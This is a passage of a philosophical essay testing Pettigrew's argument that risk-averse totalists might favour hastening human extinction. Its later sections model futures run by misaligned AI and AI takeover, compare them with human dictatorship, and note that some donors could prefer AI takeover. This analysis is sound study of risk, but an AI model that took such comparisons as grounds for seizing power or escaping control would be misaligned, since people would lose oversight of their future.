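The numerator depends on how much more likely happiness is than misery, and the denominator depends on how unlikely happiness is. In the following table, the happy future is always a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, as Pettigrew supposes, and only the absolute probabilities change.

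| Probability of the long happy future | Probability of the long miserable future | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 7.7 |

Misery is 50,000 times more likely in the last row than in the first, yet a donor must be far more risk-averse to prefer extinction there. With k = 1.6, the attitude Pettigrew calls moderate, the donor again prefers to prevent extinction once the chance of the happy future exceeds about one in 2,200. With k = 2.6, that chance must exceed about 6%. Whether the donor prefers extinction therefore depends on how improbable Pettigrew makes the long happy future, and he does not argue for his figure. He argues only that the mediocre future is by far the most likely because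 it can come about in so many ways.

Pettigrew's 2021 essay for Cardiff University has the same weakness. It considers three possible futures, which are painless extinction, a trillion happy lives, and a trillion miserable ones. The Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy lives by twice as much as it raises the chance of the miserable ones, while the Quiet End Foundation lowers both by the same amount. Pettigrew concludes that even a slightly risk-averse donor will choose the Quiet End Foundation, but this depends on the starting probabilities, which he doesn't give. If the happy future starts at 1% and the miserable one at 0.5%, he is right, because any exponent above about 1.09 is enough. If they start at 60% and 30%, the donor needs an exponent above 3.6.

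Some people think that a future close to the best possible is fairly likely. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues against concentrating only on existential catastrophe. It treats as the main defence of that focus a claim it calls Dichotomy, which is that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value. Someone who accepts Dichotomy, and doesn't think a future of close to zero value is nearly certain, has no reason to accept a probability like one in 100,000 for a near-best future.

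Curved value can also reverse the ranking, but under a different condition. If the two extreme futures are equally large, the curve −e^(−aW) from the previous section favors extinction when e^(aV) is greater than p/s. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so making both futures a thousand times likelier would not change the result. With Pettigrew's ratio of a hundred, the curve must be steep enough that one more unit of welfare is worth more than 10,000 times as much in the miserable future as in the happy one. That weighting is severe, though perhaps not absurd for someone comparing a world of torment with a world of bliss. If a donor is unsure how likely the happy future is, her verdict may depend on which of the two theories describes her caution.

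### The almost certain future that is worth almost nothing

Pettigrew values the mediocre future at 10^11 units, which is what ten billion people would enjoy in a decade of extraordinary pleasure. If that welfare is spread across ten billion people for a billion years, the average life is a hundred million times less good than one in the long happy future. He values extinction by the same standard, assuming that all of humanity together produces 100 units a year until it dies out.

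These numbers are small beside 10^19, but the mediocre future has a 99% chance of happening, so risk aversion barely discounts it. If that future were worth ten times as much, the break-even exponent would rise from 1.41 to 1.75. If it were worth twenty times as much, no exponent in the reasonable range would favor hastening extinction. Even then, a life in the happy future would be five million times as good as the average life in the mediocre one. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, the break-even exponent would rise to about 1.94, and if its probability were slightly lower still, below about 1 in 103 million, the exponent would leave the reasonable range.

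Pettigrew's model also includes no outcomes in the eight orders of magnitude between the mediocre future and the happy one. Suppose we add a good future worth 10^16, a thousandth of the best case, with a probability of 1%, and, for symmetry, a bad future worth −10^16 with a probability of 0.01%. At k = 1.5, the ranking returns to normal, and the break-even exponent becomes about 1.86. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a future a thousandth as good matters far more to a risk-averse donor than a one-in-100,000 chance of the best future. Pettigrew compresses the range of possibilities to make the argument easy to follow, but this affects the result because the theory is sensitive to how probable each level of value is.

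This shows that someone could accept REU, call herself moderately risk-averse, share Pettigrew's hundred-to-one odds in favor of happiness, and still conclude, against Pettigrew, that she should support preventing extinction. It does not show that every risk-averse totalist must agree with her, because with k = 2.6, adding the two futures does not change Pettigrew's ranking.

### Pettigrew's own tests

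Pettigrew varies several of his assumptions, starting with the probability of extinction in the coming century. His figure of one in a hundred is cautious. In August 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability at one in fifty, and the philosopher Toby Ord had put it at one in six. Pettigrew finds that for any exponent k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation beats the Happy Future Fund whatever the probability of extinction. The result also holds when the charities change that probability by anything from one in ten million to one in a hundred, and by still larger amounts for k = 1.5.

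Both tests are correct, but the two quantities they vary do not appear in the break-even formula, so changing them could hardly have affected the results. Pettigrew runs no test in which the long happy future becomes much more probable.

Pettigrew then considers whether a flourishing civilization is good for reasons beyond the pleasure in it, such as its art, philosophy and science. A world of misery has no matching source of extra badness, so counting them would raise the value of the long happy future without changing that of the miserable one. At k = 1.5, he finds that the usual ranking returns if these achievements multiply the happy future's value by more than 2.5, though solving his equations directly gives about 2.85. Someone who thinks that knowledge and beauty matter for their own sake could readily accept a multiple of that size. But the required multiple rises quickly with risk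 aversion. At k = 1.6, Pettigrew finds that even an eightfold increase is not enough, and at k = 2 the required multiple is about 900.

Another proposal is that the existence of intelligent beings, or of moral agents, is good whatever they do. That would add value to the miserable future as well as the happy one, and might be enough to restore the usual ranking. Pettigrew doubts the premise. He thinks we value human existence because of what humans might do, such as love each other and make art, and in a long miserable future they never do these things. If human cruelty causes the misery, that future might be even worse than the suffering alone would make it.

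He responds similarly to the suggestion that people want humanity to continue and that satisfying this wish is good. He thinks people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, so the miserable future would thwart their wish. He makes the same point about obligations to past generations, who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would continue, but presumably not in slavery for a billion years.

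Counting animals and artificial minds does not help the longtermist either. If including them multiplies the value of every future by the same factor, the rankings stay the same under both REU and expected value. If the additional minds would exist only in the long futures, Pettigrew says, the Quiet End Foundation's advantage grows. He adds that the trend in human well-being, which supports the hundred-to-one odds, has no parallel among farm animals, whose numbers have grown enormously while their average well-being has plummeted.

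The result is more fragile when some of the money goes toward improving the future. To keep the comparison fair, Pettigrew supposes that both charities do this, each in effect doubling the chance of the happy future and dividing the chance of the miserable one by a number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, it comes out ahead only when n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation is still ahead when n is 9. Pettigrew concludes that longtermists would have to rebalance their spending very dramatically to satisfy a donor with k = 2. But the required n rises little for higher values of k. Solving the model for k = 2.6 gives an n of only about 10.3, because by then the small but nearly certain benefits of the mediocre future outweigh the remaining risk of misery.

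### Preferences about chances of one in 100,000

Pettigrew's moderately risk-averse person prefers 35 happy lives for certain to a 50% chance of 100, 72 to an 80% chance, and 4 to a 10% chance. All three preferences fit r(x) = x^1.6, and someone with that risk function would choose the Quiet End Foundation.

The preferences Pettigrew describes also fit other risk functions, such as r(x) = 0.3x + 0.7x^2, which rises from 0 to 1 and is convex, as risk aversion requires. Under this function, the three gambles are worth 32.5, 68.8 and 3.7 lives, so a donor who uses it has all of these preferences. Yet she gives the long happy future a weight of about 3 in a million, a hundred times the weight x^1.5 would give it, because her function is nearly linear for probabilities close to zero. For her, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about 290 million units, and she has no reason to consider the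 Quiet End Foundation.

| Risk function | Worth of a 50% chance of 100 lives | Worth of a 10% chance of 100 lives | Weight of a best outcome with probability 10^-5 | Preferred charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^1.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 | 1 in 100 million | Quiet End Foundation |
| 0.3x + 0.7x^2 | 32.5 | 3.7 | 3 in a million | Happy Future Fund |

The two donors barely differ over ordinary gambles. They disagree about the survival of humanity because their curves behave differently at odds of one in 100,000, and the three preferences don't determine how the curves behave there. Power functions discount a best outcome without limit as it gets less likely. Many people do ignore tiny chances of enormous prizes, which a defender of Pettigrew could count in favor of this discounting. But people who ignore one chance in 100,000 usually ignore one chance in ten million as well, and the reversal requires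 a donor who neglects the prize while giving great weight to the far less likely catastrophe. REU permits that combination, but it is doubtful that preferring 35 certain lives to an even chance of 100 commits anyone to it.

### Making the future less miserable

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the donor shouldn't work to hasten extinction, even if her exponent is well above the break-even point and she accepts all of Pettigrew's probabilities.

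She wants to avoid a long miserable future, and hastening extinction is an indirect way to do that. She could instead support work against what might make a long future miserable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. If such work shifts some probability from the miserable future to the mediocre or happy one, the result is better than shifting the same probability to extinction, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

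That claim does not depend on REU. One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Moving a little probability from misery to extinction raises the chance of doing at least as well as extinction. Moving it from misery to the mediocre future raises that chance by the same amount, but also raises the chance of doing at least as well as the mediocre future, so the resulting prospect stochastically dominates the first. Any REU chooser whose risk function always rises must prefer the second change, because it also increases the weight on the step up in value from extinction to the mediocre future.

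The comparison holds for equal reductions in the probability of misery, and one could object that the same money would not buy equal reductions. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that threats to a long future are hard to remove for good, since they could return centuries later. Pettigrew's model gives an idea of how effective direct work would need to be. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 10^-5, but because misery is already so unlikely, it lowers the probability of misery by only about one in a trillion. At k = 1.5, a project that left extinction risk unchanged would be as good as the gift if it lowered the probability of misery by 6 in 10 trillion, or about six millionths of the original risk. It is unknown whether any actual project could achieve this, or whether any charity could change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000.

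Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that extinction could happen as cleanly as the model assumes. They think humanity is very unlikely to end by universal consent, and that realistic attempts to cause extinction would probably involve violence in the present that would leave any survivors with a worse world. An attempt could therefore increase both the chance of extinction and the chance of a long, miserable future.

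A very small added risk of lasting misery would defeat Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose that an attempt to cause extinction raises its probability by 10^-5, as in the model, but also carries some extra risk of lasting misery. At k = 1.5, the donor's whole gain disappears if that extra risk is 6 in 10 trillion, about one seventeen-millionth of the added chance of extinction. Greater risk aversion does not raise this threshold much, because the donor then also cares more about the side effect. At any exponent, an extra risk of about one ten-millionth of the added chance of extinction is enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody could be that confident that such an attempt would either succeed completely or leave no lasting harm.

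In a footnote, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that their argument doesn't rule out that extinction soon would be better than extinction later if a donor could simply choose between them, but they hold that she can't. This leaves the theoretical puzzle unsolved, since a risk-averse totalist might still have to regard humanity's survival as bad news. But their argument blocks the inference from that judgment to action, without requiring her to be any less averse to risk.

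Their recommendation also differs from the one longtermists usually base on expected value. Even if a donor with a high exponent and Pettigrew's probabilities has a reason to avoid the Quiet End Foundation, she still has no reason to support the Happy Future Fund. She should put her money into improving the quality of the long future, or into helping people now.

No other direct reply to Pettigrew seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 after Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's. In practice, though, priorities may have moved in the direction they recommend. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports her sense that longtermists now give more attention than before to risks from AI other than extinction. She suggests that the causes are social influences within the movement and changes in the world, such as the speed of AI progress and worries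 about government in the United States, but does not list risk aversion as a cause.

### Waiting for a useful option

A donor who fears a miserable future might still want humanity to survive for now. Survival would give people time to learn how good the future is likely to be, and to acquire the power to prevent disasters elsewhere in the universe. A new option can't make things worse for someone who maximises expected value, since she is free not to use it.

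Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this reasoning can fail under REU. In their example, there are two planets, ours and a nearby one on which a civilization will emerge unless humanity prevents it. There is a 30% probability that all civilizations become dystopias and a 70% probability that they all become utopias. A utopia on one planet is worth 100 units, a dystopia −100, and a planet with no civilization 0. With r(x) = x^2, the existence of just one civilization has an REU of −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so the chooser would prefer that none existed, which has an REU of 0.

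Humanity can die out now, leaving the other planet to face the gamble, or wait to find out whether it is feasible to build a technology that could reach that planet and prevent a civilization from emerging there. The probability that it is feasible is one half. If it is, humanity will use the technology and then die out. If not, humanity will die out and the other planet will face the gamble.

| Fate of the other planet | Probability if humanity ends now | Weight | Probability if humanity waits | Weight |
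|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dystopia (−100) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| No civilization (0) | – | – | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Utopia (100) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| REU | | −2 | | −15.5 |

The chooser therefore prefers to end now, although waiting might let her stop a gamble she considers unacceptable. Waiting halves the probability of both dystopia and utopia, but utopia loses more of its weight. Under x^2, halving the probability of the best outcome cuts its weight by three quarters, while the weight of dystopia falls by a little under half.

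Her attitude is close to contradictory, because she would give something up to prevent a choice that she expects to think right when the time comes. If she waits and the technology works, she will use it, since 0 is better than −2. But before she knows whether it will work, she would rather not have the chance to use it. If she could wait and commit to never using it, the other planet would face its original gamble and the REU would be −2 again.

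The example uses a probability close to the worst case for waiting. If the technology had a chance p of working, the REU of waiting would be −2 − 56p + 58p^2, which is lowest when p is about 0.48. Waiting is the better choice only if p is higher than about 97%.

Philosophers already knew that REU can give people a reason to avoid free information. Buchak defends this on the grounds that information can mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this defence doesn't work here, because waiting for an option to arrive doesn't mislead anyone. They leave open whether the result is a weighty reason to abandon REU. Either way, it removes one easy answer to Pettigrew's challenge. Unlike a donor who maximises expected value, a risk-averse donor can't assume that humanity should survive merely because survival keeps its options open.

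The result also shows that fear of risk differs from fear of suffering. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that anyone who truly took on all the world's suffering would, if they could, destroy this planet and others like it. A person with that aim would have a reason to wait for the technology to do this, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's chooser, who is concerned about risk, would not.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that both planets share one fate. Suppose instead that each has its own independent 70% chance of becoming a utopia. If both planets have civilizations, there is a 49% chance of two utopias, a 42% chance of one of each, and a 9% chance of two dystopias. With r(x) = x^2, this prospect is worth about 13.6, compared with −4 if the planets share one fate and 0 if neither has a civilization. A chooser with this risk function who would reject one such gamble should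 therefore accept two independent ones together.

In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that a planner who considers a public policy along with the other risks that society will face should favor some policies that would look too risky alone, and that longtermists should plan this way. This does little to answer Pettigrew, because his four outcomes already describe the whole of human history. If one political order or one technology will settle humanity's future, that future is a single gamble, and there are no other risks to pool it with. If humanity will instead divide into many societies whose fortunes are largely independent, a billion years of misery for everyone is much harder to imagine, and so is a billion years of bliss.

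### Which futures a grant makes likelier

Pettigrew assumes that when a gift makes extinction less likely, the surviving futures gain that probability in proportion to how likely they already were. About one part in ten million goes to the long miserable future. His ranking depends on this assumption. At k = 1.5, the donor should instead support the Happy Future Fund if a world saved by the gift would be less than about 0.4 times as likely to become miserable as other surviving worlds. At k = 2.6, the threshold is about 0.1.

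By contrast, a risk-neutral donor would continue to fund prevention until the rescued worlds were about a hundred times as likely as others to turn out miserable.

Proportional division is plausible for some dangers. Deflecting an asteroid leaves people's institutions and values roughly as they would have been without the asteroid, so the rescued world is an ordinary surviving world. Proportional division is less plausible when the way a civilization escapes a danger also changes its risk of tyranny. Avoiding a catastrophic war by learning to cooperate probably lowers that risk, while avoiding it by submitting to a single permanent regime raises it.

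## How the gamble differs when the danger is AI

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization in humanity's place, at least for a very long time, so it makes sense to model the event as a single outcome worth about zero. AI does not fit this model. An AI system that killed everyone would still be running afterwards and might build its own civilization. Humans might also survive with no say in what happens, or a small group might use AI to rule everyone else permanently.

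Totalism counts the welfare of artificial minds, if they have any, so its ranking of human extinction caused by AI depends on the AIs that replace humanity. If those AIs live wonderful lives, extinction may rank near the top. If they are not conscious, it ranks about the same as extinction by asteroid. If they suffer in vast numbers, it ranks at the bottom, and a risk-averse donor has an especially strong reason to prevent it. Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction would not apply to that last case, because it assumes that extinction ends the risk of misery.

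People could also lose control without any sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labor and thought, people will lose influence over economies, cultures and states, partly because voting and consumer choice will matter less. People in such a world might be comfortable, neglected or miserable. For a totalist, the world's value depends even more on what the AI systems do with everything else, so disempowerment could also rank almost anywhere among the possible outcomes.

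Permanent rule by a few people is different again, because this worst outcome can happen only if humanity survives. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which civilization survives. MacAskill said he thinks a permanent lock-in of institutions or territory is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. AI could enforce a regime's rules indefinitely and might even keep its rulers alive, and settled star systems might be easier to defend than to conquer. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

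### What current estimates measure

Surveys often ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, published answers it had collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

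According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the previous round of the survey asked researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave people powerless in a comparably lasting and serious way. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the new round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The respondents behind these figures disagreed widely. About half gave at least 10%, and about a quarter at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the answers in a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, were 1% or lower. Expertise in building AI may also be a poor guide to this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning experts know little about the core concepts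 of AI safety. But the AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

Estimates by well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

In September 2026, two researchers gave figures specifically for the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put it above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.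 The same week, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," though people might survive such a loss of control.

The definition of extinction can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. One commenter, finm, put the chance of this well below 1% this century, because an AI that outlived humanity would count as intelligent life. MacAskill gave a 1% to 5% chance of passing a point after which technological intelligence would never evolve again. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, thinks AI successors would probably not matter morally. He put the chance that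 misaligned AI will wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90% if there is no moratorium.

A combined figure such as 10% is of little use to a risk-averse donor, who needs to know how it divides among empty worlds, worlds that AIs fill with good lives, and worlds of misery. None of these questions covers that division or the chance of a future worse than extinction.

### A case with stipulated numbers

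The following case uses made-up numbers to show how much the division matters. Its 10% chance of extinction matches the median answer to the AI Impacts question, but the case treats the whole 10% as extinction that leaves nothing of value. The other probabilities are not based on a survey.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | 0.30 |
| Middling | 0 | 0.59 |
| Human extinction | 0 | 0.10 |
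| Misery | −1 | 0.01 |

Suppose that a project only makes extinction slightly less likely, and that the probability removed from extinction is divided among the other three futures in proportion to their current probabilities. The break-even exponent, found in the same way as for Pettigrew's model, is about 3.8. This is well above Buchak's limit of about 2.6, so every donor whose risk aversion is within that limit should support the project, even though it also makes misery slightly more likely. Pettigrew's break-even exponent was only 1.41 because the happy future was much less likely in his model.

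If misery has a probability of 0.05 and the middling future 0.55, the break-even exponent falls to about 2.6. Moving four percentage points from the middling future to misery is enough to make the most cautious reasonable donors indifferent. Few people could confidently say which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

The result also depends on how bad the misery is. Tyler John, a grantmaker who took part in the debate, said that maximising pleasure feels "meh" to him but maximising suffering sounds awful. Changing the value of misery from −1 to −10 in the first version of the case lowers the break-even exponent from 3.8 to 1.9.

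It is useful to work out how much of a good future the donor would give up to avoid misery. Let p be the probability of the good future and s the probability of misery. One percentage point of added misery then cancels this many points of added probability for the good future:

[(1 − s) / p]^(k−1)

This is the slope of the risk function at 1 − s divided by its slope at p. In the original case it equals 3.3^(k−1), which gives the following exchange rates.

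| k | Points of good future that offset one point of misery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 2.6 | 6.8 |

Suppose a project prevents extinction and spreads that probability proportionally across the other outcomes. It then raises the probability of a good future by 30 points for every point it adds to the probability of a miserable one, so it passes easily at all of these exponents. The ratio is worse for other projects, and on some views about what would follow human extinction.

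### Futures run by AI

Suppose that all of the extinction risk in the original case comes from AI, and that the AIs' civilization might be as good as the good future or as bad as the miserable one. If humans survive, the chance of a good future is one in three and the chance of a miserable one is about 1.1%. Preventing human extinction replaces the AIs' chances of a good or miserable future with these. The table shows who should favor preventing extinction.

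| Chance that the AIs' future is good | Chance that it is miserable | Donors who should prevent human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | those with k below 3.8 |
| 20% | 0 | those with k below 3.2 |
| 30% | 0 | those with k below 2.0 |
| 40% | 0 | none |
| 20% | 2% | all |
| 40% | 5% | those with k above 1.5 |

In the first three rows, the better the AIs' prospects, the less risk aversion it takes to oppose prevention. The bottom two rows reverse Pettigrew's result. If an AI that kills everyone is more likely than surviving humans to create misery, and less likely to create a good future, then preventing extinction stochastically dominates doing nothing, and no degree of risk aversion favors doing nothing. In the last row, a risk-neutral totalist would let the AIs take over because their future is better on average, while a donor with k = 2 would save humanity because the worst case is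 more likely under the AIs.

As long as the AIs are less likely than humans to produce a good future, a donor who fears misery should prevent human extinction if she thinks the AIs have more than about a 1.1% chance of producing a miserable one. An AI might do so without being cruel, by running enormous numbers of minds because they are useful and being indifferent to how they feel.

Most published arguments concern the average value of such a future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a Forethought series, MacAskill (2025) treats both human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) as futures worth roughly zero. His series focuses on making good futures better and largely sets aside futures that are bad on balance, though he says that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority on some values.

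In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) is more optimistic. He expects AI systems to share many human concepts and to pursue goals that are broadly good by human standards, because developers reward them for being kind and honest far more consistently than evolution rewarded people.

Davidson also gives a reason for doubt. Developers are running out of internet text, and future systems may get most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward whatever gets the work done. An AI trained that way may want to make progress every minute and use resources well, and care little about anything people value. If it took over, it might waste large parts of the future, though Davidson still expects it would create a lot of value.

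He calls his note rough, and much of its evidence comes from the behavior of systems that have never held power. It seems hard to tell a 20% chance of a good AI civilization from a 40% chance on that basis, yet in the table that difference determines whether prevention is supported or opposed. The chance of misery is no easier to estimate. John expects suffering, whether deliberate or accidental, to account for only a very small part of how future beings use their energy, but this is a judgment, not a finding.

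### Futures run by a few people

Davidson mainly compares AI taking over the world with a person doing so with AI's help, and he leans toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed, so its values would probably be worse than those of a typical AI. But a person who seized power would not be typical either. Davidson expects such people to have more "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He also thinks people are more likely than AIs to do evil out of sadism or revenge.

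He mentions some points on the other side. Much human cruelty is a means of getting or keeping power, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less use for cruelty. People also know roughly how human values vary, but they are massively uncertain about the values of future AI.

Some people disagree with him. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. The commenter added that the topic often came up at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

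A risk-averse donor could accept that conclusion about averages and still prefer AI takeover. Suppose that a world run by AI would be empty of value, while a human dictator would bring about a good future with a probability of 20%, misery with a probability of 5%, and something middling otherwise. Human takeover is clearly better in expectation. But it offers only four percentage points of good future for each percentage point of misery, and at the exchange rate from the original case, a donor with a k above about 2.2 would require more than four. She would therefore prefer AI takeover. She could do more good by supporting a project that made both kinds of takeover less likely, so this preference isn't a reason to help the AI.

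*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some indication of how likely human takeover is. It reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and considered centralization of power among the five most severe. They put the chance that it will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, and above 10% with cost-effective countermeasures, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

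The experts' definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A harm could meet this definition and still end within a decade. To count as misery in the stipulated case, a tyranny would have to last for most of the future, affect most of the minds that will ever live, and make their lives worse than not existing. An 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is therefore compatible with either a 5% or a one-in-a-million chance of such a future.

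### What each kind of AI safety work changes

Different kinds of AI safety work shift probability between different futures. The next table gives the approximate value of shifting one percentage point of probability in the original case, in hundredths of the value of the good future, assuming again that human extinction leaves nothing of value.

| Change | k = 1 | k = 1.6 | k = 2 | k = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
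| From extinction to the other futures, in proportion | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| From extinction to the good future | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| From misery to the middling future | 1.00 | 1.59 | 1.98 | 2.56 |
| From misery to the good future | 2.00 | 2.37 | 2.58 | 2.94 |

For a risk-neutral donor, reducing the risk of misery by one percentage point is about three times as valuable as reducing the risk of extinction by the same amount. At k = 2.6, it is about 26 times as valuable. But misery is much less likely than extinction, so comparing proportional reductions may be fairer. For a risk-neutral donor, halving the risk of extinction is about three times as good as halving the risk of misery. The two are equally good at a k of just under 2, and at k = 2.6 halving the risk of misery is about two and a half times as good. Moderate and severe risk aversion both support preventing extinction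 here, but they can imply different priorities within AI safety work.

*Alignment* research tries to give AI systems the goals that their makers intend. If it turns empty or miserable futures into good ones, the result stochastically dominates the alternative, and every donor should favor it whatever her exponent k. The value of turning an empty future into a good one shrinks as k rises, but it never reaches zero.

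Alignment in the narrower sense of obedience is less clearly good, because a would-be dictator could own an obedient AI. If obedience mainly replaced AI takeover with the human takeover described above, donors with a k above 2.2 should oppose it. MacAskill recommends instilling good and reflective values in AI as well as a willingness to accept correction. To do this for an AI that writes software, Davidson suggests training it in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes rating its conduct as well as its code. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to seize power, and more likely to create a good future if it did seize power. Nobody seems to have tested whether traits trained this way would last in a system with that much power.

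Some work only keeps people alive, for example by protecting them against an engineered virus that an AI could release, or by maintaining refuges where a few could survive. The proportional assumption is probably too generous for such work. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving is more likely than others to be uncoordinated or badly run, so its future is likely to be worse. A risk-neutral donor should still save such a world if a good future is more likely than misery. A risk-averse donor with k = 2.6 should save it only if a good future is more than about 6.8 times as likely as misery. The average surviving world in the original case has odds of 30 to 1, so a rescued world could have odds about four times worse and still be worth saving.

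MacAskill thinks that work on the quality of the future could add much more value than work on survival. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and can then expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future the best possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Risk aversion can lower or raise that ratio, depending on what "10% as good" means. At k = 2, the ratio falls to 16 if every surviving future is a tenth as good as the best, but rises to 176 if survival brings a one-in-ten chance of the best future and otherwise nothing. His example includes no futures with negative value, and adding some would further favor work on quality for a risk-averse donor.

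Measures against concentration of power might include independent oversight of AI companies or limits on the military use of AI. When they work, they move probability from misery to middling or good futures, and risk aversion makes that kind of change more valuable. But a measure that spreads powerful AI among many developers, so that none of them dominates, may make it more likely that one of them loses control of a system. A donor with k = 2.6 would accept losing up to 6.8 points of probability of a good future for each point of probability of misery averted, while a risk-neutral donor would accept losing only one. No study seems to have estimated the actual ratio.

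In the debate Tremlett hosted, MacAskill mentioned another possibility, which is to try to make a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone. He said there is hardly any interest in this. If such work made AIs less likely to create suffering, it would be worth more to a risk-averse donor than to a risk-neutral one, and it would be useful in exactly the cases where other safety work had failed.

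Slowing AI development could change several of these probabilities at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives expert forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, for different speeds of AI progress. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert saw a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figure is 10%. In that rapid scenario, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about speed, the experts expected the number of authoritarian states among those ten economies to stay about the same.

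If slowing development reduces both dangers, risk-averse donors have more than one reason to favor it. But the forecasts compare worlds in which progress turns out slow or rapid, and don't estimate what would happen if governments deliberately slowed it. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the best pace for the next five years, 34% preferred faster progress than today's, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

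A deliberate slowdown might also need an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere, and people could misuse that authority. Suppose a moratorium halves the risk of extinction in the original case, from 10% to 5%, but makes permanent tyranny of the miserable kind more likely. For a risk-neutral donor, the moratorium remains worthwhile until it raises the probability of such tyranny by about 1.6 percentage points. For a donor with k = 2.6, an increase of about 0.2 points cancels the benefit. No existing forecast is precise enough to show whether a moratorium would stay below that threshold.

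## Whether moral choice may be risk-averse, and whose attitude should count

In most of the cases so far, a donor's verdict on preventing extinction depends on her exponent k. She might object that only k = 1 is defensible when other people's lives are at stake, so everyone should maximise expected value. Or she might accept that moral choices may be risk-averse but doubt that her own temperament should decide how risk-averse. Pettigrew has to answer both objections, as does anyone who cites risk aversion to support or oppose work to prevent extinction.

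### The sure-thing principle

The main objection to REU as a theory of rational choice is that it violates the *sure-thing principle*, which says that a choice between two gambles should depend only on the states of the world where their results differ. The common preferences in Allais's puzzle also violate this principle. Tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever gamble a person picks, yet people tend to choose the certain $1 million when those tickets pay $1 million and the chance of $5 million when those tickets pay nothing.

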